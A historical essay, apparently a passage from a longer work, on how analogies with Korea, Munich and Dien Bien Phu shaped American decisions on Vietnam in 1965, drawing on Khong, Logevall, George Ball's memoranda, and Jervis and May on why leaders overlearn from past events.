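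The third lesson was that skilled leaders can manage a crisis. Bundy said in a speech the following spring that the episode had "extraordinary pedagogical importance", according to Commentary's *The Missiles of October* (1982). The Kennedy team drew conclusions from it about crisis management, military strategy and relations with the Soviet Union. Yet the leaders controlled less than they thought. On 27 October an American U-2 strayed over Siberia, and the fighters that took off to protect it carried nuclear missiles. Blanton's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be* describes this as one of several possible flashpoints that the highest officials mostly knew nothing about. Robert Kennedy had warned Dobrynin of a chain reaction that would be very hard to stop. The president made the secret offer partly because he feared losing control, so hiding the offer also hid how little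 he trusted his ability to manage events.

### Did the missile crisis mislead the planners of the Vietnam War?

In early 1965 Johnson began bombing North Vietnam, and he intensified the campaign by stages. Cyrus Vance, then the deputy defence secretary, recalled in an oral history interview that officials had seen gradually applying force succeed in Cuba and expected the same result in Vietnam. The military historian Eliot Cohen argued more broadly, according to a summary by the United States Institute of Peace, that the confrontation with Khrushchev gave the small circle around Kennedy and Johnson a hubris that helped lead them into Vietnam.

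Leslie Gelb, a former Pentagon official, blamed the concealment. In *The Myth That Screwed Up 50 Years of U.S. Foreign Policy* (2012), he called Kennedy's supposed triumph the central myth of the Cold War. The belief that Kennedy had succeeded "without giving an inch", as the abstract puts it (Foreign Policy, 2012), entered policy debates and stayed there. In the interview *Lessons From the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Gelb and Gwertzman), Gelb argued that the myth made it harder for presidents to do what common sense dictated.

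This argument does not fit McNamara, Bundy and Rusk, three of Johnson's chief advisers on the war. All three had been in the Oval Office on 27 October and knew about the trade, so ignorance of it cannot explain why they recommended bombing. George Ball had been in the room too, but he became the leading opponent of escalation inside the government.

The argument works better for people who were not in that room. Johnson did not know about the trade, and neither did Vance, according to the list of nine. McNaughton, who had taken down the Jupiters without learning why, became one of the Pentagon's main civilian planners for Vietnam. He maintained in an oral history interview that the removal had nothing to do with settling the missile crisis. Whether the truth would have changed their advice is less clear. Kennedy gave up little by removing fifteen obsolete missiles, while a compromise in Vietnam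 might have meant accepting communist rule in Saigon.

Gelb's claim about political risk is harder to dismiss, because it could be true even if nobody believed the myth. McNamara and Bundy knew about Kennedy's trade, but they also knew how Stevenson's reputation had suffered. An official who proposed a compromise in 1965 could not cite the best precedent for it without revealing the secret. But the fear of looking weak was older than the missile crisis. Johnson remembered how opponents had blamed Truman for "losing" China to the communists in 1949.

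The chronology also favours other explanations. Kennedy had sent thousands of military advisers to South Vietnam before October 1962, and his adviser Walt Rostow proposed graduated retaliation against the North in 1961. Gelb himself had given a different account in an earlier book with Richard Betts. *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) argued that successive presidents escalated because they believed in containing communism and feared the consequences of defeat, though they did not much expect to win.

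Secrecy also cannot explain all 50 years in Gelb's title, because the basic facts of the crisis were publicly available after 1989. Sestanovich (2012), who challenged Gelb in *Of Myths and Missiles*, observes that these facts have been known for a long time. Kaplan (2012), in *What the Cuban Missile Crisis Should Teach Us*, complains that many eminent people still seem unaware of them.

Vance's recollection is the most direct evidence of a link between Cuba and the bombing, but he gave it after the bombing had failed, when blaming a mistaken analogy was more comfortable than admitting poor judgment. He was also talking about how to use force. Success in Cuba probably made officials more confident that they could control a bombing campaign, but they had other reasons for thinking South Vietnam was worth a war.

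## 1965: Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu in the Vietnam decisions

Cyrus Vance traced the gradual bombing of North Vietnam to Kennedy's success in Cuba. Yuen Foong Khong gives more weight to the Korean War. In *Analogies at War*, he asks why President Johnson chose the way of fighting he did in 1965 over milder and harsher options. He uses declassified papers and interviews with senior officials to argue that analogies with Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu can account for the choice.

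### The choices before Johnson

France ruled Vietnam as a colony until 1954, when the Viet Minh, a communist-led independence movement, captured a large French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. A conference at Geneva then divided the country at the 17th parallel, with a communist government in the north and a US-backed, non-communist one in the south. By early 1965 South Vietnam was losing ground to the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas whom the North supplied and directed. About 23,000 American soldiers were there as advisers.

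The Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku on 7 February and killed eight soldiers. That day McGeorge Bundy, who was visiting South Vietnam, recommended "sustained reprisal" in a memorandum that the encyclopedia entry *McGeorge Bundy and Robert McNamara* reprints in part. Johnson chose a campaign that began with a few targets in the southern part of North Vietnam and moved slowly towards Hanoi. He could also have kept to single raids after each attack, or accepted the Joint Chiefs' advice to bomb heavily from the start.

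The bombing, which began in March, did not stop the Viet Cong. By the summer they had regained the initiative and were hurting the South Vietnamese army badly, according to the Pentagon's own secret history, excerpted in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online (National Archives Site)*. In July Johnson had five main options:

- withdraw;
- keep American forces at about 75,000 and try to hold on;
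- send about 100,000 more soldiers without mobilising the country;
- send the soldiers, call up the reserves and declare a national emergency;
- attack the North with the heavy bombers of the Strategic Air Command.

McNamara wanted to send the soldiers and call up 235,000 reservists. Johnson agreed to send the soldiers but not to call up the reserves. On 28 July he announced that American forces in Vietnam would rise to 125,000 at once and that he would send more later.

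A determination to contain communism would explain why Johnson refused to withdraw, but it does much less to explain why he picked the third course over the fourth or the fifth. Khong tries to account for that choice.

### The six diagnostic tasks

In Khong's account, leaders use an analogy to perform six diagnostic tasks. They compare the new situation with a past event to define the situation, judge how much is at stake and find a course of action. They then use the same event to evaluate that course, by predicting whether it will succeed, judging whether it is morally right and identifying its dangers.

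The later tasks depend heavily on the definition. An official who sees a war as a rebellion rather than an invasion will probably think that less is at stake, that foreign troops will achieve less, and that sending them is harder to justify.

Khong writes the inference as AX:BX::AY:BY, where X is the known likeness and Y the expected one. If A is Korea and B is Vietnam, X could be a communist north attacking a non-communist south, and Y could be the south's survival once American troops arrived. But a leader could also take Y to be war with China, another outcome of the Korean War.

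North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and American-led forces under the United Nations drove its army back. That autumn they advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border. China sent in several hundred thousand soldiers, pushed them south again and fought them for more than two years. The armistice of 1953 left the border close to where it had been, at a cost of about 36,000 American lives. An official who reasoned from this war in 1965 would have gone through the six tasks roughly like this:

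1. **Definition.** One state is attacking another across a recognised line. The Viet Cong are North Vietnam's instrument, not a South Vietnamese rebellion.
2. **Stakes.** They are very high, as they were in 1950, when Truman had compared the invasion of South Korea with the aggression of the 1930s. If the attack succeeds, communist governments will try the same elsewhere.
3. **Prescription.** The United States should send its own troops to defend the south.
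4. **Success.** American troops can probably save the south, because they did so in Korea. They do not have to conquer the north.
5. **Morality.** Helping a victim of aggression is right. In 1950 the United Nations endorsed it.
6. **Dangers.** If the United States threatens the north's survival or comes too close to China's border, China may enter the war.

The sixth task sets Korea apart from the other analogies. On 22 July Johnson asked the Joint Chiefs whether sending hundreds of thousands of American troops would bring China into the war. The Army's chief of staff did not think so. "MacArthur didn't think they would come in either," Johnson replied. General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, had assured Truman in October 1950 that China was unlikely to intervene.

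### What Korea explains that Munich does not

Someone who drew on the Munich agreement would also have seen aggression in Vietnam and thought the stakes enormous. Khong argues that the analogy inflates the stakes and supplies moral certainty. He also writes that Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend of Johnson's, repeatedly told the president that Vietnam was not another Munich, to no effect. Henry Cabot Lodge, soon to return to Saigon as ambassador, made the comparison at a White House meeting on 21 July. According to a presidential aide's notes, published by the Office of the Historian as *Notes of Meeting*, Lodge said that staying out carried a greater risk of world war than going in, and saw a "similarity to our indolence at Munich".

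The Munich analogy illustrates only the dangers of doing too little, so a leader who relied on it alone would have had no reason to bomb slowly. The defence analyst Jeffrey Record treats Munich and Vietnam as perhaps the two most influential analogies in American policy since the Second World War, but Khong considers Korea more important than Munich in the decisions of 1965.

The French war supported the opposite conclusion on nearly every question. An official who started from it would have seen a nationalist movement fighting a foreign army, expected the foreigners to lose, and feared that public support at home would collapse before the enemy did. A leader who reasoned from only one of the three events would have judged the options roughly as follows.

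| Option | Munich | Korea | Dien Bien Phu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | Against | Against | For |
| Hold at the present level | Against | Against | Doubtful |
| Gradual bombing and 100,000 more troops | Acceptable, but slow | For | Against |
| Full mobilisation or immediate heavy bombing | For | Against, because of China | Against |

Only the Korean analogy supports Johnson's choice over both the milder and the harsher options. Political scientists call this comparison a congruence test because it checks whether the choice fits the belief. Khong combined it with process tracing, following the argument through the documents to see whether the belief came up.

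The Korea analogy fits the bombing well. Johnson expanded the campaign in small steps, which gave him time to watch for a Chinese reaction. He also kept aircraft away from the Chinese border and approved many of the targets himself. In his memorandum of 20 July, McNamara described the aim as convincing the communists that the odds were against them, if possible without widening the war to China or the Soviet Union.

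The evidence on troop numbers is mixed. On 21 July McNamara worried that the American force was becoming so large that North Vietnam might expect an invasion, and he wanted public actions that would show otherwise. Calling up reserves could also have sent Beijing the wrong signal. But according to the notes, McNamara and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said they would stop at another 100,000 men because South Vietnam could not absorb more. Korea was also an ambiguous precedent for mobilisation. Truman had called up reserves and declared a national emergency in 1950, so an official could have cited Korea in favour of McNamara's plan.

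### Bundy's answer to the French precedent

Officials took the French analogy seriously enough to rebut it in writing. On 30 June McGeorge Bundy circulated a memorandum on whether the comparison was useful, reproduced as Digital History's *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965). He concluded that despite "superficial similarities" the two situations were "not fundamentally analogous".

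Most of the differences he cited were political. France had fought to restore colonial rule, while the United States was helping a government that had asked for it. The war had divided French opinion, and the National Assembly never allowed conscripts to serve in it. A Harris poll published two days earlier had found that 62 per cent of Americans approved of Johnson's handling of Vietnam.

These points are accurate, but Bundy compared France in 1954, at the end of its war, to the United States in 1965, near the beginning of its own. By 1954 the French had been fighting for more than seven years and had lost nearly 6,000 French and Foreign Legion soldiers in 1952 and 1953 alone. To judge whether Americans would tire of the war in the same way, he needed to know what the French had thought of their war in its first year.

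His military figures were less reassuring than his conclusion. He counted 470,000 men for France and its local allies against 350,000 Viet Minh, or about 1.3 to 1. The Americans and South Vietnamese had 320,000 against as many as 194,000 Viet Cong, or about 1.6 to 1. This slightly better ratio leaves out more than 300,000 regular soldiers of the North Vietnamese army, who he said remained in the background. If even half of them came south, the communists would have the larger force.

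### George Ball's case that Vietnam was not Korea

George Ball, the under secretary of state, challenged the Korean analogy directly. In October 1964 he wrote a long memorandum for Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy in which he listed the main differences:

- The United States had fought in Korea under a clear United Nations mandate, and in Vietnam it had none.
- Dozens of countries had supported the effort in Korea, many of them with troops or other aid, whereas in Vietnam the Americans were largely alone.
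- South Korea had a stable government, and South Vietnam had one weak government after another.
- The South Koreans had recently gained their independence and were fresh for a fight, but the Vietnamese had been at war for almost twenty years.
- The Korean War began when a large army crossed a border. In Vietnam men and supplies had slipped in gradually, and much of the world saw an internal revolt.

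The last of these differences affects how the war is defined, and the others affect the chances of success and the moral case. If Ball was right, American troops would be defending a government that few of its citizens were willing to die for, against an enemy that did not have to mass its forces where Americans could destroy them.

Ball's colleagues never answered him point by point. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and the assistant secretary of state for the region, circulated a 42-page paper on 19 October that set out five options. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the episode, the paper "did not attempt to meet all Ball's arguments". Johnson did not see Ball's memorandum until late February 1965, after he had approved the bombing campaign.

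Ball tried again that summer. In *Cutting Our Losses in South Viet-nam*, reproduced by Teaching American History, he argued that wider bombing would not achieve American aims and risked bringing in China and the Soviet Union. In his memorandum of 1 July, quoted by ADST, an organisation that records diplomats' oral histories, he told Johnson that nobody could assure him of victory "no matter how many hundred thousand" foreign troops he sent. *A Compromise Solution for South Vietnam*, also reproduced by Teaching American History, proposes accepting some short-term setbacks to avoid "what may well be a long-term catastrophe".

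Ball made his last full case to Johnson on 21 July. He asked whether the Viet Cong would avoid large battles, as they had against the French, and Wheeler answered that constant harassment would make them fight somewhere. Ball also showed Johnson a chart of American casualties in Korea against public support for that war, and warned that rising losses would create pressure to strike at the heart of North Vietnam. Although he thought the Korean War was a poor guide to whether American troops could win in Vietnam, he too relied on it, to predict how a long war would erode support at home.

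Johnson asked whether leaving Vietnam would be like pulling out of Korea. "It is not analogous," Bundy said, because the United States had a settled position in Korea and would not have one in Vietnam. The record does not make clear which Bundy was speaking, but both supported the war. He had conceded that part of the comparison did not hold, and nobody followed up the point.

Ball failed to persuade Johnson partly because he had no attractive alternative to offer. When Johnson asked for one, Ball said that the United States should take its losses, let the Saigon government fall apart and negotiate, and that the communists would probably take over. To anyone who already judged the stakes by Munich or Korea, a communist takeover was the disaster the policy was meant to prevent. Johnson told Ball that he had pointed out the danger but had not proposed another course.

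Ball also weakened his own dissent. American Diplomacy's *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007) introduces a study of his opposition, which it describes as phased and sometimes inconsistent. On 21 July he assured Johnson that he was committed to going ahead if that was the decision. This loyalty probably kept him in the discussions, but it also showed the president that he could overrule Ball with little consequence.

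First-hand experience mattered on both sides, as Ball and Dean Rusk each compared Vietnam with the Asian war he had watched from close by. Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French government in the 1950s. In an interview that Columbia University hosts, he attributes his doubts partly to having worked with the French during their "agonies in Dien Bien Phu". Rusk had been the assistant secretary of state for the Far East when North Korea invaded South Korea.

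### Why officials kept to a poor analogy

Khong uses psychology to explain why intelligent people chose the Korean analogy and kept using it. He argues that people usually pick the past event that comes to mind most easily and looks most like the present on the surface. Korea and Vietnam were both Asian countries that bordered China, and each was divided at a numbered parallel into a communist north and a non-communist south. These similarities were easy to see. The strength of the southern government and the source of the guerrillas' recruits mattered more to the outcome, but judging them required local knowledge. Psychologists have found the same preference for surface similarity in laboratory experiments.

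Once people have matched a new case with an old one, they use the old case to fill in what they do not know about the new one. They accept evidence that fits and explain away evidence that does not, so they can keep believing the analogy despite facts that should have ruled it out.

At the meeting of 21 July, for example, Ball's colleagues accepted one of the main differences he saw between Korea and Vietnam. Lodge said that Saigon had no tradition of national government and that the Americans should not take the present government seriously. McNamara expected Nguyen Cao Ky, the prime minister, to fall soon. Yet Lodge concluded that the United States should do what it had to "regardless of what the Saigon government does", and McNamara still wanted the troops.

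This fits Khong's account but does not prove it. An official might have thought that the war would probably go badly but that leaving would be worse, in which case he had weighed the evidence rather than explaining it away.

### Did the analogies shape the decision?

Johnson, like other leaders, has been suspected of citing history only to justify himself. He certainly used it that way in public. At his press conference on 28 July, he cited Hitler and Munich as a reason to fight.

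Khong answers this suspicion partly by counting officials' analogies. Korea was the most common in both public and private sources, and the French war was more prominent in private. An administration that wanted only to sell the war would have had little reason to discuss a French defeat in private, let alone to write a long memorandum on why it did not apply. The counts are weaker evidence of influence, since officials may repeat a comparison because everyone around them does. The content of the private remarks is more informative. Johnson's remark about MacArthur would not have helped sell the war, because it gave a reason to fear the policy he was about to adopt.

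The July meetings are weaker evidence than they look, because Johnson may already have decided. On 17 July, before the debate of 21 July, Vance cabled McNamara in Saigon that the president intended to approve the troops his commanders wanted. In *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, Johnson describes further consultations up to 25 July, when he took McNamara and others to Camp David. He may have been keeping his options open, but he may also have wanted a record of having heard every view. Ball's memorandum of October 1964 is better evidence, because it shows that the Korean analogy was common enough inside the government to need refuting several months before the bombing began.

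The historian Fredrik Logevall offers the most developed rival explanation in *Choosing War* (1999). He argues that Johnson had a real chance to get out of Vietnam after his landslide election victory in November 1964. Most American allies and several leading Democratic senators doubted that the war was worth fighting, and many officials were privately gloomy about the prospects. In his view, Johnson and his officials escalated mainly to protect credibility, by which he means the country's reputation, the Democratic Party's and their own.

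The documents contain many references to credibility. According to a 1964 policy statement, published by Vancouver Island University as *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam*, the world regarded the conflict as a "test case" of whether the United States could help a country resist a communist war of liberation. When Ball proposed leaving, Johnson asked whether the United States would not lose credibility by "breaking the word of three presidents".

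The Korean War had ended in a draw that left the south intact, so the analogy gave officials no reason to expect victory. That fits Logevall's account of them as gloomy. One of the Bundys told Johnson on 21 July that no single action would bring quick success but that "we are not going to be thrown out", which amounted to predicting another Korea. Ball replied that he feared getting bogged down without winning, not being thrown out.

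Khong mainly objects that arguments about containment and credibility explain why the United States fought but not how. A president who wanted above all to show resolve had good reason to bomb hard and mobilise openly. Khong also thinks that officials' beliefs about credibility came partly from Munich.

This reply is more convincing about the bombing than about the troops. Johnson had a strong domestic reason not to call up the reserves, because doing so would have meant a long debate in Congress while Medicare and the Voting Rights Act were awaiting final passage. That explains his choice in July at least as well as a fear of provoking China does, but it does not explain why he bombed so cautiously. McGeorge Bundy cited polls in which almost 80 per cent of Americans with an opinion approved of the bombing. In Congress, the Republican Melvin Laird was attacking the administration for sending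 ground troops without seeking total victory.

The political scientist Gavan Duffy made the broader objection that Khong gave too much weight to individual reasoning and too little to structure, meaning the conditions in which any leader has to act. Khong (2002), in *The Agent–Structure Debate and America's Vietnam Options*, replied that Duffy had failed to judge the book by the outcomes it set out to explain. Duffy (2003), in *The Agent-Structure Co-Constitution and the Vietnam Commitment Decisions*, answered that Khong's defence rested on a false division between individual reasoning and structure. Khong's point is valid but limited. Ball and McNamara faced the same Cold War and recommended opposite policies, but structure may still explain why so few officials sided with Ball.

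Even without the memory of Korea, a president would have had reason to fear China, which had tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and shared a border with North Vietnam. Mel Gurtov, in *From Korea to Vietnam*, argues that the two wars were directly related through American global strategy and China's security concerns, and that the Chinese threat was central to American decisions in both.

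Korea added the belief that China might enter the war at a point the United States failed to foresee. In early 1966, Ball wrote in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson* that China would enter the war beyond some threshold, that nobody knew where it lay, and that the United States had misjudged it in Korea. Johnson's remark about MacArthur expresses the same idea. Neither man could have learned from a map or an estimate of Chinese strength that confident assurances about China might be wrong. This is the best argument that an analogy changed the policy, though it concerns the limits on the war more than the decision to fight it.

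The warning was also probably sound. China sent about 320,000 engineering and anti-aircraft troops to North Vietnam from 1965, and historians who have used Chinese sources think that China would have fought if the Americans had invaded the North. Officials were wrong to expect that American troops could save South Vietnam as they had saved South Korea, the part of the analogy that Ball had attacked.

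## 1973 to 1976: Jervis and May explain why some events teach too much

The historian Ernest May published *"Lessons" of the Past* in 1973. RealClearWorld's *What If We Are Wrong?* (2021) quotes his claim that foreign policy makers "ordinarily use history badly". May argued that they seize on the first parallel that comes to mind, usually a recent one, without looking for others or asking how well it fits. In 1976 Robert Jervis explained why some events come to mind so readily and why people keep believing the lessons they took from them.

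### Truman and the invasion of South Korea

One of May's cases is President Truman's decision to fight in Korea. American military planners had concluded in 1947 that South Korea had little strategic value, and US combat troops had left by the summer of 1949. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described a line in the Pacific that the United States would defend, which left out South Korea. When North Korea invaded in June, Truman sent American forces within a week. He later wrote that on the flight back to Washington he had thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, which Japan, Italy and Germany had seized in the 1930s while the democracies stood by. May concluded that the government had let the memory of the 1930s override its own assessment of South Korea's strategic value, without anyone redoing that assessment.

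Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, cites the same reaction as an example of an analogy that comes before careful analysis. Truman could instead have thought of the many nineteenth-century European wars that did not concern the United States.

May's criticism is a little too harsh. The planners of 1947 had mainly asked what Korea would be worth in a world war with the Soviet Union, which did not settle what to do about an attack on Korea alone. Truman also had a second precedent in mind. On 26 June he told an aide that Korea was "the Greece of the Far East". In 1947 he had sent money and military advisers to help the Greek government against communist guerrillas, and by 1949 the government had won. The evidence for this precedent is better than for the first, because the aide wrote the remark down at the time, whereas Truman's memoirs came out years later. But Greece was hardly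 a safer guide, since American soldiers had not had to fight there.

### How a lesson comes to look confirmed

Jervis's full theory is in the chapter on learning from history in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which builds on his paper of 1968. It describes a process that feeds on itself:

1. An important event leads someone to expect a certain kind of behaviour.
2. New evidence arrives. In foreign affairs it is nearly always ambiguous.
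3. The person interprets it in the way they expect.
4. They count that interpretation as fresh support for the lesson, and apply it with more confidence next time.

Jervis took the third step from laboratory psychology. Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed playing cards to people, including some in the wrong colour, such as a red spade. People took longer to identify these cards and sometimes mistook them for ordinary ones. But once they had correctly identified one, they spotted others much faster. In another experiment Jervis cites, training led people to report a stimulus they expected but had not been shown.

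European statesmen made a similar mistake about Otto von Bismarck. Between 1864 and 1871 he led Prussia into wars with Denmark, Austria and France, and he used elaborate diplomacy to prepare for them. After 1871 he mainly wanted to keep what Germany had won, but for at least ten years most of Europe's statesmen still thought he had aggressive plans. His manoeuvres to keep the peace looked much like his earlier preparations for war, so each new manoeuvre seemed to confirm their suspicion.

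The odds rule for warning signs shows how far such a process can go. Suppose a diplomat starts with even odds that Bismarck is aggressive, then sees him make four moves that a peaceful Bismarck would be just as likely to make. The moves give no evidence either way, so the odds should stay even. If the diplomat instead treats each move as twice as likely to come from an aggressor, he ends up at 16 to 1 that Bismarck is aggressive.

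Contrary evidence often fails to correct the error because it arrives a little at a time. Jervis proposed that people can reconcile conflicting facts with their existing beliefs more easily when the facts come one by one than when they come all at once, since each is minor enough to dismiss.

Jervis did not think this way of reasoning was foolish, because nobody can interpret facts without some expectations, and a government that changed its view with every odd report would be no better off. Winston Churchill fitted each ambiguous German action of the 1930s into what he already believed, as Neville Chamberlain did. Churchill was right about Hitler, but Jervis found no evidence that he had been more open-minded. One of the safeguards Jervis suggested was to decide in advance what evidence would count against a belief, so that leaders would recognise that evidence if it appeared.

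### How much one event should teach

Jervis observed that Hitler's career makes leaders more inclined to see another state as an aggressor that must be met with force, but does not change the probability that it is one. He is right about the actual probability, but leaders can reasonably change their estimates of it.

Suppose a diplomat has studied 20 ambitious rulers and found two whose aims had no limit. If the next ambitious ruler also has unlimited aims, the share rises from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent. For a second diplomat, who knows of only three ambitious rulers, all with limited aims, the same event raises the share from zero to 25 per cent. He has good reason to change his mind more, because he knew of fewer cases to begin with. But if either diplomat now expects to face a ruler with unlimited aims in most disputes, he has overlearned the event.

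### Who is most affected

By 1976 Jervis had settled on four conditions under which an event has a stronger effect on a person: they experienced it first-hand, it happened early in their adult life or career, it had large consequences for them or their country, and they know few other events to compare it with.

People find it hard to forget events they took part in, because they put time and effort into them and sometimes risked their careers. Each participant also sees only part of the event. Jervis expected an official who had helped get troops into South Korea in 1950 to remember that war differently from one who had considered using nuclear weapons in it. Churchill saw the First World War from two very different positions. As the minister in charge of the navy in 1915, he promoted the attack on Turkey at the Dardanelles, which led to the failed landings at Gallipoli, and he lost his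 post. He blamed the failure on hesitation and poor execution, and continued to favour attacks away from the main front. In 1916 he commanded a battalion in the trenches. During the Second World War he resisted American pressure for an early invasion of France, and he later wrote that the loss of life in the great offensives was "graven in my mind". He also had sound military reasons for delay, including a shortage of landing craft.

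Young adults have fewer settled beliefs to fit a new event into, and what they learn from it affects how they interpret later events. Colin Powell first went to Vietnam at 25, as an army captain advising South Vietnamese troops. Thirty years later, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he opposed limited air strikes in Bosnia. He wrote in his memoirs that officers of his generation had vowed not to accept half-hearted wars once they were in charge.

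An event with large enough consequences can have this effect even on someone who was elsewhere. Menachem Begin, who became Israel's prime minister in 1977, had fled Warsaw before the Germans took it, but they killed his parents and his brother. In August 1982, while Israeli forces were besieging the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in Beirut, he wrote to President Reagan that he felt as though he had sent an army to Berlin to destroy Hitler in his bunker. The PLO had killed many Israelis, but it was far less powerful than Nazi Germany. Begin wrote the letter two months into the war, so it is better evidence of how he saw the siege than of why he invaded Lebanon.

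The fourth condition is harder to illustrate. Jervis thought that Americans might be especially influenced by a few great events because their country had relatively little experience of international politics. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper made a related argument about Chamberlain, who had come up through business and Birmingham politics and, in this view, could not imagine that Hitler was fundamentally different from him. Jervis was cautious about this, because many British public figures of the 1930s did not fit the pattern, and Chamberlain and Churchill had presumably read the same history books at school. British statesmen also knew that a Napoleon was possible, but they did not think Hitler was one. A leader can therefore know about an event and still not think of applying it.

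### What people get wrong

The most basic error is to remember what happened and neglect why it happened. Someone who knows only the outcome cannot tell which conditions produced it, or whether a new case shares them. Jervis's example, recounted in a review of his book in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, is Gallipoli. The British concluded that landings from the sea were unlikely to succeed. The Americans, who had taken no part, saw that new doctrine and technology might solve the problems, and developed the tactics that later worked against Japan. Not having been involved may have helped them think clearly, but the US Marine Corps also needed a mission the Army did not already have, and seizing defended islands gave it one.

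Leaders also wrongly assume that one event caused another because it came first. When Britain and France stopped fighting at Suez a day after Khrushchev threatened them, he concluded that his threats had worked. Jervis adds that leaders underestimate causes outside their control because they know their own actions in detail and everything else only roughly. They therefore give their actions too much credit and expect them to work again in very different circumstances.

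A success can therefore be more misleading than a failure. Norway stayed out of the First World War while sympathising with the Allies, and the political scientist Annette Baker Fox found that this made Norwegians confident they could do it again. But Germany invaded in April 1940 because it wanted naval bases there and a secure route for Swedish iron ore through the port of Narvik.

After a failure, leaders tend to reverse the policy without asking whether the alternative would have done better. Jervis counts the German invasion of 1940 as an important reason why Norway joined NATO in 1949. Yet the failure of neutrality did not show that an alliance would have saved the country. Poland had a British guarantee in 1939, and Germany still conquered it in five weeks. Norway had good reasons to join NATO, including American membership and a new border with the Soviet Union, but these reasons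 came from conditions in 1949 rather than from the invasion.

A single failure is also weak evidence that the original judgment was bad. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, points out that someone who gives an outcome a nine in ten chance may be right even if it does not happen this time. Likewise, a leader who trusts a state that later attacks may have judged the odds correctly.

Organisations can preserve these errors after the people who made them have left. In 1966 Andrew Marshall, an analyst at RAND, wrote that the lessons organisations adopt are often "unwarranted generalizations" from one very pleasant or unpleasant episode (reproduced in Automatic Ballpoint, *Andrew Marshall on Learning Lessons*, 2014). He also saw a tendency to simplify decisions by declaring some alternatives impossible. Such a lesson is very hard to correct, because nobody collects evidence about an option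 that everyone considers impossible.

### The last war and the generations that remember it

The most recent major war usually has the greatest influence. Most officials will have lived through it, even if they had no part in policy at the time, and it will have greatly affected their country. Critics often accuse generals of preparing to fight the last war, and Jervis suggested that diplomats prepare to avoid it. He reversed the philosopher George Santayana's warning about those who forget the past, writing that "Those who remember the past are condemned to make the opposite mistakes." In the 1930s many British and French leaders believed that misunderstandings had largely caused the First World War and that patient diplomacy could have prevented it, which helps explain why they conciliated Hitler. After 1945 Western governments believed that appeasement had been the mistake, and this made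 them quicker to see the Soviet Union and China as aggressors.

Both sides of an argument can reason from the last war. In January 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt announced that the Allies would demand unconditional surrender. Germany had obtained an armistice in 1918 while its army was still on foreign soil, and nationalists later claimed that traitors at home had cheated it of victory. Roosevelt wanted to prevent another such claim. May, who examined this wartime planning, called it preparing for the last peace. Paul Kecskemeti, who studied the surrender policy, found that its critics also thought in terms of the First World War.

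An event that shapes people when they are young may have its greatest influence decades later, when they reach high office. Someone who was 20 at the time of Munich was 47 when Johnson sent troops to Vietnam. People of about the same age also tend to share formative events, which can give a generation of officials similar expectations. When those officials retire, the lesson may lose influence even though nobody has refuted it.

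But people of the same age can draw on different events. Madeleine Albright was born about six weeks after Powell. In 1993, as the American ambassador to the United Nations, she argued for using force in Bosnia and asked him what the point was of having such a superb military if the government could not use it. "My mindset is Munich," she said; "most of my generation's is Vietnam." She was born in Prague and was not yet two when her family fled the German occupation in 1939.

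Albright fits Jervis's condition about large consequences but not the one about early adulthood, while Powell fits both. Jervis lists four conditions without saying how much each one counts. This weakens the theory, because a scholar can use it to explain almost any leader's choice of analogy afterwards but would struggle to predict it.

### What experience can add

A person who was present at an event may know things that a written report does not convey. Robert Coulondre was France's ambassador in Moscow before he moved to Berlin in late 1938. Throughout the spring and summer of 1939, he warned Paris that Germany and the Soviet Union might reach an agreement. He noticed, for example, that Hitler had not attacked Russia in a speech on 28 April. The two governments signed their pact in August.

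Jervis was reluctant to credit Coulondre with better judgment, because Coulondre selected and interpreted evidence in much the same way as the ambassadors who were wrong. That seems ungenerous. Soon after the Munich agreement, a Soviet deputy foreign minister told Coulondre in Moscow that he saw no way out except another partition of Poland. Officials in Paris could read about the remark, but Coulondre had heard it and knew the man, so he could better judge how seriously to take it.

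More often, experience makes people alert to one kind of danger without making them more accurate. In an experiment that Jervis describes, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. The pictures supported both readings, so neither group was right or wrong. Jervis suspected that British diplomats' profession had similarly taught them to look for aggressive states. Among British public figures of the 1930s, opponents of appeasement were more likely to have worked in foreign affairs. But he thought that Foreign Office officials had also overestimated German aggressiveness before 1914. Twenty years later, he wrote that whether they had was still an open question.

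Whether the extra alertness is worth having depends on what each mistake would cost. If *p* is the probability that a threat is real, a precaution is worthwhile when

*p* × cost of ignoring a real threat > (1 − *p*) × cost of reacting to a false one

If ignoring a real threat would do 20 times as much harm as reacting to a false one, leaders should take the precaution whenever they think the chance that the threat is real is above about 5 per cent. Jervis made much the same point without the formula. He thought that leaders generally see other states as more hostile than they are, but that correcting this tendency might not serve their interests if needless tension does less harm than misplaced trust.

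A leader who reasons this way has not overlearned anything, because he can prepare for an attack while still thinking it unlikely. He makes a mistake if his long preparation leads him to believe that the attack is probable. Nuclear weapons also made the consequences of a false alarm far worse, which is why the fears left by 1941 were so dangerous.

### Lessons that suit existing beliefs

In Jervis's account, an event changes what people believe. Critics reply that people often interpret the event to fit what they already believed. For example, both hawks and doves cite Vietnam in debates about military intervention (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2016). Some conclude that American power has limits, while others point to the atrocities in Laos and Cambodia after the American defeat and conclude that the United States should use its power more assertively. According to an essay in Virginia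 Quarterly Review, nobody can prove whether a different strategy would have won the war, although both sides assume an answer. Since people draw opposite lessons from the same war, something besides the war must help determine which lesson a person adopts.

Jervis conceded much of this. He wrote that people find an analogy attractive partly because it agrees with their other beliefs, and that analogies are not "unmoved movers". For instance, American beliefs about why the country had gone to war in 1917 may have encouraged the isolationism of the next two decades. But isolationism also influenced how historians wrote about 1917, and he found it difficult to say how much each had influenced the other.

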